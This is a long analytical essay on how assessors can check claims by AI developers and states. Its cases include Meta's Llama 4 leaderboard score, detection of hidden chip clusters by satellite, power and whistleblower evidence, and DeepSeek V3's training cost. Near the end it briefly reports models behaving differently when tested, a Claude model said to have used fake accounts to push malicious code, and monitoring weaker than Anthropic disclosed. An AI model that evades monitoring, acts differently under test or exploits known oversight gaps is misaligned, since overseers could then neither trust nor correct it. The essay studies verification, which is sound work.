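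Regulators already had precedents. In 1974 Volkswagen paid $120,000 to settle a case about devices that switched off pollution controls in some of its cars. In 1998 seven truck-engine makers agreed to pay more than $83 million in penalties because their engines polluted more on the highway than in tests. These cases gave regulators a good reason to test cars on the road, but as much reason to suspect the BMW as the Volkswagens.

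AI evaluators face a similar difficulty if a model can recognize a test. The closest equivalent of the road test would be to observe the model in ordinary use, under conditions the developer didn't choose.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

The best-known AI case concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard then run by an organization called LMArena. A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The votes produce a score for each model. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by *d* points should win this share of their contests, if ties are ignored:

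Expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% of votes and a lead of 20 points to about 53%.

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised Maverick's performance for its cost and mentioned that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard, enough for second place. The downloadable version was different, and users noticed that it seemed worse. LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons in which the experimental version tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the released version ranked 32nd by April 12. The change in rank exaggerates the difference because many models had similar scores.

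In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. Meta's announcement is a good example of information that is true but selective. It contained the word "experimental", but most readers would still have assumed that the score was a fair guide to the model they were about to download.

Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumor that the company had trained its models on test answers. Yann LeCun, then leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had also said he had almost nothing to do with the project, so he may have heard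 this from others. His statement fits what LMArena found but doesn't settle the rumor about test answers.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the leaderboard over three months before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 in the same period. They collected about 5,800 contests from the site and worked out who had made the unnamed models from the models' answers about their identity. Developers didn't have to publish the results for every version, so they could test many and reveal only the best.

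The best of several scores will usually be too high even if the models are identical. The researchers tested this by entering the same model twice without telling LMArena. It scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores were within each other's margin of error, but selecting the higher one would still have improved the model's rank.

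The two sides also disagreed about the size of this effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that these figures depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed between versions, and estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes.

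A simple calculation supports an estimate closer to LMArena's if the versions are equally good. The margins of error in the identical-model test imply that luck moves a score by roughly 10 points in either direction (one standard deviation). The highest of 27 such scores will be about two standard deviations above the average:

Expected gain from luck: 2.0 × 10 = 20 points

This gain disappears as new users vote. But if some versions really are better at pleasing voters, choosing the best one can produce a larger, lasting gain. That gain is legitimate if the developer releases the winning version, though an assessor shouldn't mistake it for an improvement in, say, scientific ability.

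Both sides had a stake in the dispute. The paper disclosed that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena depends on developers and users trusting its rankings. It denied giving large companies special treatment and said it would test private versions for any developer if it had room, but it didn't dispute the count of 27.

The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026), a developer that wants a score published through an early release on the site must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. It also marks pre-release scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and publishes a list of retired models.

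Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently later set of rules, still lets developers test several unreleased versions under anonymous labels, receive the results privately, and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had wanted the leaderboard to publish every result and limit the number of private versions, suggesting three at a time. The current rules would catch a company that did what Meta did with Maverick, but not one that revealed only the best of 27 scores.

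### Whose record counts

Most AI companies have short records. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and DeepSeek and xAI in 2023, so an assessor may have only a few releases to examine, and the people behind them may have left. LeCun said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4 and sidelined the whole generative AI organization. Meta's *Llama 4* page for developers now lists a newer family of models called Muse. The leaderboard episode is weak evidence about Muse if the team was to blame, but it is more relevant if the cause was pressure to announce a high score, because the new team may be under the same pressure.

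A state's record of deception about weapons may not predict its behavior on AI either. The Soviet military and a few ministries ran the biological weapons program to evade a treaty. An AI start-up in the same country would have different managers and different reasons to lie. The record is more relevant if the same ministry runs a secret AI project or prepares the statements that assessors read. Such records also do little to distinguish the leading AI powers, since the United States and China have both hidden military programs.

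A clean record may mean only that nobody has caught the subject. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dishonest company misleads the public about one release in five, and that outsiders expose 30% of such deceptions. The chance of exposure at any one release is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. An honest company always keeps a clean record:

Chance that the dishonest company has a clean record after 5 releases: 0.94^5 ≈ 0.73

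After 20 releases: 0.94^20 ≈ 0.29

An assessor who began with a 20% probability that the company was dishonest would lower it to only about 15% after five clean releases and to about 7% after 20. If outsiders could not check the company's claims, the probability would remain 20% even after 20 clean releases.

The most useful record is a narrow comparison between the test scores a company announced before each release and the scores independent testers obtained afterward. If a company's scores have held up several times, the next scores it announces deserve some credit. That credit shouldn't extend to its claims about models it keeps in-house, because nobody outside the company has been able to check them.

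Such comparisons can also be unfair to open companies. Outsiders caught Meta within days because they could download Maverick and compare it with the version on the leaderboard. A company that offers its models only through its own servers could switch to a weaker version after the launch, and its record might not show it.

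## How much of an AI program can be hidden

An assessor who knows a subject's motives and record must also judge whether it could carry out a deception, which the checklists call opportunity and means. A subject hiding an advanced AI program has to conceal chips, buildings, electricity use and people, some of which are much easier to hide than others. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that computing hardware is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because large-scale AI development needs so much of it.

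| Trace | What it reveals | Who can observe it | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much computing power a program could have | Manufacturers, customs officials, analysts of company accounts | Where the chips are and what they are doing |
| Buildings | Location, size and dates of construction | Anyone who buys satellite images | Who uses the computers inside |
| Cooling | Roughly how much heat the computers produce | Anyone who buys satellite images | Whether the computers are running AI |
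| Electricity | Roughly how much equipment is running, and when | Utilities and their governments | Whether the customer is a data center or a factory |
| Suppliers | Who bought equipment, and through whom | Sellers, customs officials, investigators with trade data | Purchases missing from the records |
| Staff | What the program is for | Colleagues, journalists, intelligence services | Anything the staff don't know or won't discuss |
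| Publications | What researchers are working on | Anyone | Work that the subject keeps to itself |

An international assessor can buy satellite images, read publications and search some trade records without anyone's permission. For other information, the assessor depends on companies, governments or people willing to talk.

### Counting the chips

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, a widely used AI chip made by the American company Nvidia.

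Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so outsiders can estimate how many exist. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared total production with the number of chips that Epoch AI, a research group, had traced to an owner:

Frontier AI chips produced: 20.2 million

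Traced to the company that owns them: 15.7 million (78%)

Remainder: 20.2 − 15.7 = 4.5 million (22%)

Epoch AI attributed about 1.12 million of the remaining chips to China. The other 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten thought researchers could probably trace much of the remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They used this figure, which is their own judgment, as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

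The limit helps refute extreme claims, such as a rumor that an unknown group has a secret cluster of five million chips. But it applies only to chips whose owners are unknown, and knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that housed about 3 million of the chips, or just 15%, although it was looking only for large sites. A company could buy all its chips openly and still run some of them in a building that no outsider has identified.

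Ownership records can also be out of date. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. The central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. If the accounts still list a smuggled chip under its first buyer, that chip is among the 15.7 million traced chips and not in the remainder, so a million is not a strict upper limit.

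It would be a worse mistake to treat the gap as evidence of a hidden cluster. The missing chips could be in small companies that nobody has tried to trace, in warehouses, or in the hands of smugglers whose customers run ordinary businesses. Some of them may not exist. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the estimate of total production is 5% too high:

Chips that were never made: 20.2 million × 0.05 ≈ 1.0 million

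An error of that size would account for the whole gap.

A million chips in one place would also be hard to hide. At about a kilowatt each, they would need 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. An assessor should therefore use the accounts to estimate the maximum number of chips overall, and physical evidence to estimate the maximum at any one site.

Trade records can show how particular chips went missing. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At the price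 the universities paid, about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would have contained about 440 chips.

This is good evidence that restricted chips reached China, but 500 chips are less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's central estimate. Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and investigative reporting, so more than half of its central estimate is an inference about undocumented smuggling.

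In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommended tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centers, which they thought might be hard to detect. They also expected developers to get better at training one model across several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten added that if governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement began. But an assessor would need the manufacturers' records, and no agreement yet requires anyone to provide them.

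### What satellites can see

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers look for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations in satellite images. They use documents such as building permits to find a more precise address, and compare images from different dates to see when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs.

Outsiders can estimate a data center's capacity in detail without being sure who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry updated in September 2026, lists a data center in Nebraska with about 199,000 H100-equivalents, 237 MW of power for its computers and a capital cost of $9 billion, but marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that even a perfect analysis of a data center might not show who uses it. Epoch AI also warned that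 it would miss some obscure sites, and that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power.

Cooling equipment is the best visible sign of a data center, and it becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compared three sizes:

| Computing power | Electricity | Typical cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
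| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The largest of these sites would fit into about 2,000 square meters, and the smallest would fit inside a 12-meter container. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. It doesn't prove that the building is a data center, because 3% is still 30,000 buildings in every million. Some of those, though, have small rooftop units that look different from the tall towers at a 10 MW site.

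Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that satellites reliably reveal undisguised sites above about 10 MW, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. The 10 MW figure comes from a small test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program to identify data centers. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites were above 10 MW, or how often the program misclassified other buildings as data centers. If there were 20 large sites, a program that missed one in ten on average would still have a 12% chance of finding them all (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). A program that found half of all small sites would have about a 6% chance of missing all four in the test (0.5^4 ≈ 0.06). The test had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so we can't tell from it where in that range detection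 begins to fail. The comparison of cooling equipment is better evidence for the drop in detection than the test.

The 10 MW limit on the size of a hidden site rests on a single analysis. That analysis shows that outsiders can detect sites of this size, but it doesn't establish that smaller ones are undetectable. More effort might reveal some of them, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than published research describes.

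The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that if somebody is, an outsider can't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They had little evidence about deliberate concealment and called the range very uncertain. An assessor who reports that satellite images show no secret data center should give both limits, because they differ by a factor of ten.

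Both will probably rise as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to grow to 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, on 395 MW. From its figures:

Power for each H100-equivalent in 2026: 237 MW ÷ 199,000 ≈ 1.2 kilowatts

Power for each in 2028: 395 MW ÷ 904,000 ≈ 0.44 kilowatts

Computing power of a 10 MW site: about 8,400 H100-equivalents in 2026, and about 23,000 in 2028

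A site of the same size, with the same cooling, would have nearly three times the computing power. Every year or so, assessors who use the 10 MW limit will need to recalculate how much computing power it corresponds to.

Other sensors have narrower uses. Aircraft and drones can photograph a building from the side and in finer detail, but the state can bar them from its airspace. Instruments that measure vibration or noise can help confirm a suspicion about one building, even an underground one, but they have to be nearby, so they can't search a whole country.

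### Electricity

Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, while a data center draws about the same amount all the time. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW load in its records, but couldn't tell from this pattern alone that the site was a data center, because aluminum smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines show the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government figures for 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

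Smaller loads are harder to pick out. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimate that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A site that draws 0.1 MW also resembles many ordinary businesses with refrigerators or equipment that runs overnight.

Electricity records are most useful in combination with images. If a building looks like a warehouse but uses 10 MW day and night, the assessor has found an incongruity that the owner should be able to explain. Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and power records as independent evidence, which is reasonable when a private utility keeps the records. If the state being assessed owns the utility, however, the records are a controlled channel, and an international assessor will probably not receive them anyway.

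### Staff and publications

Only people and documents are likely to reveal what a data center is for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for governments to concentrate on. It recommends anonymous channels and large rewards for whistleblowers, and suggests asylum for them and their families. The SEC already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An international assessor could set up a confidential channel fairly cheaply, but would need a government to offer asylum and probably to fund the rewards.

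The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for interviews by giving inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. It also lets members request short-notice inspections anywhere in another member state, though none has ever done so. Assessors of AI programs have no right to interviews or inspections and can only request them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence work as largely independent ways to check compliance. It notes that all three have precedents but rates the effectiveness of each as unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

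*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether a company could automate AI research in secret, also argues that the risk of a leak increases with the number of people who know. Suppose, with an invented figure, that everyone who knows about a secret project has an independent 0.1% chance each year of telling an outsider:

50 people: 1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 5% chance of a leak in a year

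1,000 people: 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

The result depends almost entirely on the assumed 0.1% annual chance that any one person will expose the project, and the Soviet biological weapons program suggests that this can be much too high. The program employed tens of thousands of people and ran for about 15 years before a defector exposed it. If 20,000 people worked there throughout, they put in 300,000 person-years of work. Even allowing for the many who didn't know what the program was for, the annual chance that any one of them would expose it was tiny. If each person's chance were 1 in 300,000, a project of 1,000 people would have only a 0.3% chance of exposure each year.

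Staff are a much better source of information about hidden AI work in countries where they can change jobs, talk to reporters and sue their employers. This can make an open society look worse than a closed one. If an assessor hears ten complaints from employees of American AI companies and none from a Chinese military laboratory, the difference probably has more to do with the risks of speaking out than with the amount of wrongdoing.

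Whistleblowers may also be mistaken, or have seen only part of a project. The checklist questions about direct access and past accuracy apply to them as much as to officials.

Publications are safer to collect. The IAEA already analyzes scientific literature in its nuclear inspections, and Scher thinks the same practice would work for AI. It would mainly catch people who aren't hiding, such as researchers who openly oppose the rules. A well-known researcher who stops publishing may have joined a secret project, or may work for one of the many AI companies that don't let their staff publish their best work.

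### The chance of catching a covert project

Nobody has searched for secret AI projects often enough to establish a success rate. The closest published figures are for easier problems. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter at a declared site detected hidden training in about six runs out of seven within a day, even against the strongest countermeasure tested. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), which models secret weapons programs, uses assumptions that match the IAEA's assessment of a roughly 90% chance of detection. Nuclear inspectors have legal access to declared sites and can measure uranium, so 90% would be far too high an estimate for an AI assessor who has only satellite images and public records.

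Plan A, proposed by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. In a passage quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the agreement could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Of 20.2 million chips, that would be about 20,000 to 280,000, although the world will have many more chips by the time anyone signs such an agreement.

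The group gave this range an 80% probability. It also wrote that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and were still very uncertain. The estimate covers only unambiguous evidence. The United States might have many suspicious purchase records and satellite images before it had proof.

More confident estimates have appeared since. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, says that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast about the plan, put about 99% of AI computing power in large data centers that their owners could declare. These estimates all come from work on the same plan, so they don't independently confirm one another. They are compatible with Epoch AI locating only 15% of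 chips, because Epoch AI used public sources, while the plan assumes that two governments would share customer records and admit each other's inspectors.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Its draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues think compliance can be verified because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips.

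A state might sign the treaty and then cheat. MIRI accepts that some chips would go missing, and one member of its staff guessed between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. MIRI expects this to be too few for a serious project, and points out that hidden chips would gradually wear out. It also argues that leaders who believed superintelligence could kill everyone would demand much more intrusive inspections than they accept today, and would threaten cheats with sanctions or the destruction of their data centers.

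This is a fair answer if all leaders hold that belief. It is less reassuring if only some do, because the states with the strongest reasons to cheat would probably be those that take the danger less seriously.

Harack and colleagues were also fairly optimistic. Even under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, they found that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement. Baker and colleagues thought states could eventually become confident in verification too, but warned that states could probably circumvent the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. Most international assessors have nearly nothing beyond satellite images and public information, which Baker and colleagues regarded as useful supplements to stronger methods.

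Koopmanschap and Barten were more doubtful. They divided treaty enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, keeping new chips from going missing, and finding chips already hidden. They argued that as AI needs less computing power, the search for hidden chips will fail first, because smaller sites leave fewer traces and look more like ordinary buildings. The eight proposals they reviewed focused more on monitoring known sites. Their doubts are somewhat more credible because their employer, the Existential Risk Observatory, campaigns for governments to address the risk of human extinction from AI, and so has little to gain by making a treaty look hard to enforce.

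The two sides are closer than they appear. MIRI's guess of 10,000 to 500,000 missing chips includes the whole range of hidden sites that Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out. Their main disagreement is about how much a project of that size could achieve. On 10,000 chips like those DeepSeek used, V3's official training run of 2.788 million chip-hours would take:

2,788,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 279 hours, or less than 12 days

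V3 is now well behind the best models, and a secret project would have far less computing power than the leading developers. The Omaha site alone has about 20 times as much as a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, so the doubters' case gets stronger each year.

For now, an assessor should rely mainly on the doubters' figures, because the optimists assume inspections and chip records that don't yet exist. If a search finds no secret data center, the assessor should lower the estimate of how much is hidden only to the extent that the search was likely to find one.

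### What leaves little trace

Physical evidence is much better for estimating a program's maximum size than for determining what it has achieved. Much of the work that makes AI more capable needs little equipment. Scher cites a study of the new techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Researchers had developed about half of those techniques with less computing power than eight H100s, which fit in a single server. Scher knew of no method that could reliably find every such cluster. Even MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100-equivalents would allow much of this research to continue without monitoring.

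Small experiments aren't always enough to test an idea, because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at a large scale. A team that wanted to test its ideas at that scale would need more chips, which would make it easier to detect. An assessor who finds no large hidden site can therefore be somewhat more confident that a subject hasn't secretly tested its ideas in a frontier-sized model, but the subject may still have new ideas.

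A finished model is just as hard to judge from outside. Suppose two companies each train a model for three months on 50,000 chips, and one has a much better method. Satellite images and power records would look the same for both, even if only one model could find serious flaws in banking software. To tell them apart, an assessor has to test the models or see their work, usually on terms the companies set.

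A stronger model kept for in-house use needn't leave any physical sign either, because it can run on chips that everyone knows the company has. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers it plausible that companies would want to automate AI research in secret if this produced extremely powerful systems within a few months. It also lists reasons they might fail, including leaks, foreign spies and the possibility that developers can't improve a model without customers using it.

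The same automation would weaken the evidence from staff. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any treaty takes effect, and thinks they will be considerably harder to detect than human researchers. In the earlier example, 1,000 people had a 63% chance of leaking a secret within a year. If AI agents replaced all but 50 of them, the chance would fall to 5%, even if the project had as many chips and used as much electricity as before.

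## Testing evidence that the subject controls

Satellite images and power records can't show what a model can do, so judgments about capability depend mostly on material that the subject supplied or could have influenced. The checklists on manipulability of sources and evaluation of evidence are most useful here. The table applies them to the evidence an AI assessor usually receives.

| Channel | What the subject can select, alter or withhold | Independent check |
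|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Failed experiments, costs, the definition of a term such as "training" | Recalculate from the report's own figures, and ask to see the underlying records |
| Benchmark score | The tests, the version of the model, the number of attempts | Outsiders put new questions to the released version |
| Test access | The model, its safeguards, the time allowed | Repeat some of the tests on the released version |
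| Staff interview | Who is available and what they may discuss | The assessor picks the names and compares answers with records and former staff |
| Leak | Planted or incomplete documents, pressure on other possible sources | Find something concrete to verify, or a second source with separate access |
| Official statement | Wording, timing, omissions | Compare it with legal filings, earlier statements and test results |

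About once a year, the IAEA compares a state's nuclear declarations with its own inspectors' findings and with open sources, as *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains. AI assessors have plenty of declarations, including the system cards in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks, but very few inspections. Krawec recommends building a public database of open sources on AI, which researchers could do without permission from any state or company. The IAEA's database collects new items twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day filtering them. With a similar database for AI, an assessor could quickly check whether a company's new announcement conflicts with what it published a year ago.

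### The cost of training DeepSeek's V3

In December 2024 DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million, and some outsiders suspected that it was hiding a much larger number of chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains enough figures for a rough check with the rule used for the EU's threshold, six operations per parameter per token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the calculation starts from 37 billion:

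Operations: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Chip time: 2.788 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 1.0 × 10^10 seconds

Speed required: (3.3 × 10^24) ÷ (1.0 × 10^10) ≈ 330 trillion operations per second per chip

DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In theory the chip can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and twice as many at the 8-bit precision that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Developers never reach the theoretical maximum. Meta reported between 380 and 430 trillion per chip when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on H100s, so 330 trillion is believable.

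This check only tests whether the stated hours were enough for the stated number of tokens. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and twice as many hours, the calculated speed would be the same. If it had reported the tokens correctly but used twice the hours, the speed would be about 165 trillion operations per second per chip, which is slow but possible. The check could only have exposed a much larger understatement, such as a claim of 300,000 hours, because the run would have needed about 460,000 even at the chip's maximum 8-bit speed.

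Outsiders can confirm the number of parameters because DeepSeek published the model, but they must rely on the company's own report for the number of training tokens and chip-hours. The report's other figures are consistent with these. At 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, the main stage of training comes to 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips. This consistency doesn't rule out deception, because a company competent at falsifying its figures would also have made them consistent.

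The bigger problem is what the $5.576 million covers. Apart from the earlier research and experiments that DeepSeek openly excluded, it omits the price of the chips, because DeepSeek counted only an assumed rent. At $30,000 each, roughly what Chinese universities later paid for restricted Nvidia chips, buying the cluster would have cost:

2,048 × $30,000 ≈ $61 million, or 11 times the stated cost of training

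DeepSeek's budget also leaves out salaries and, apparently, the cost of developing a second model. DeepSeek used a reasoning model from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason, but it budgeted only 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000, for that whole stage of training, which is far too little to include developing the R1 model.

None of this makes the figure false, and DeepSeek put the main exclusions in the sentence after it. But the report's abstract says V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training" and mentions no exclusions. Many readers never got further, or didn't pass the exclusions on. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models written for academics, gives $5.6 million as the estimated cost of the training process. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares $5–6 million for V3 with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, without establishing that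 the two figures cover the same things. It isn't surprising that investors and journalists also dropped the exclusions when technical writers did.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. That figure is a better guide to what it takes to become a frontier developer, although DeepSeek also used the servers for many other jobs and shared them with the hedge fund that founded it. In September 2025 DeepSeek wrote in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000, again counting only the training. If the US agencies were right in September 2026 that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on copied answers, American developers had paid for some of V3's abilities.

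These findings are all compatible with 2.788 million hours, so an assessor can accept that number as plausible for the final run, but should not use the dollar figure as the price of building a frontier model.

### How far behind the open models are

The abilities of open-weight models are much harder to exaggerate, because anyone can download the models and test them. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Raschka used general benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If Moonshot falsely claimed to have overtaken every competitor, outsiders could refute the claim within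 days, as happened with Meta's leaderboard score for Llama 4.

Some Chinese developers may train their models to do well on popular tests, but the difference between three months and six or seven could also have ordinary explanations. The two estimates were made seven weeks apart, and a new release can quickly close part of a gap. Developers also have different priorities, and one that wants to sell office software has little reason to spend money training its model to break into networks.

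The way researchers express a lag in months can also create a difference. They ask how long ago the leaders had the score that the follower has now, so the answer depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Suppose, with invented figures, that an open model is six points behind on both of two tests, and that the leaders gain two points a month on one and one point a month on the other:

General test: 6 ÷ 2 = 3 months behind

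Cybersecurity test: 6 ÷ 1 = 6 months behind

An assessor who still suspected special preparation could give Kimi and a closed rival new questions written after both models came out. If Kimi's score fell much further than its rival's, that would strengthen the suspicion.

The lag is also a political question. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China wrote in November that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. They relied partly on a September report from an American developer, which they did not name in that passage. The developer had found that the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from five months earlier. That gap is only a month or two shorter than Epoch AI's estimate, covers one skill, and was reported by a competitor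 of Zhipu. The committees also cited the US standards agency NIST, which called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. NIST's ranking compares the model with other open models, so it doesn't establish how far the model is behind closed ones.

Independent measurement limits exaggeration much better than concealment because it covers only models that outsiders can use. A Chinese laboratory that kept its best model private would appear further behind than it was. If an American company did the same, the open models would look closer to the frontier than they were.

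### Testing a model that the developer supplies

A developer can also limit the capabilities of the version that outsiders test. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, and that at first only trusted testers would get its most powerful capabilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anyone who tested the public version would therefore have underestimated the model. OpenAI disclosed these limits, but a company could impose the same ones secretly, and testers would get the same results.

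A tester can reduce this risk by getting written confirmation of which version it has and which safeguards the developer has removed. It should also keep the model's answers so that, after the release, it can put some of the same questions to the public version and ask the developer to explain any large difference.

A model may also behave differently when tested without its developer intending it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute over whether this explains why some newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5.

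Some testers have had much better access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models wrote before answering. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. This access greatly reduces the problem of the withheld model, provided that each company actually supplied its best one. A tester could check by asking several engineers separately which model they use for their hardest work.

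### What reviewers see and readers don't

An assessor without such access can sometimes rely on a reviewer who has it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the report for METR, using a fuller internal version than the public one. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", that is, models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

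Anthropic had an innocent reason for withholding some of this material. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company wanted to keep specific weaknesses out of search engines and out of the text used to train future models. That is sensible, since a model that had read about a gap in its monitoring might exploit it. But people who read only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring. An assessor who can't see withheld evidence should ask a reviewer who has seen it whether it strengthens or weakens the subject's case. The reviewer can usually answer without revealing anything sensitive.

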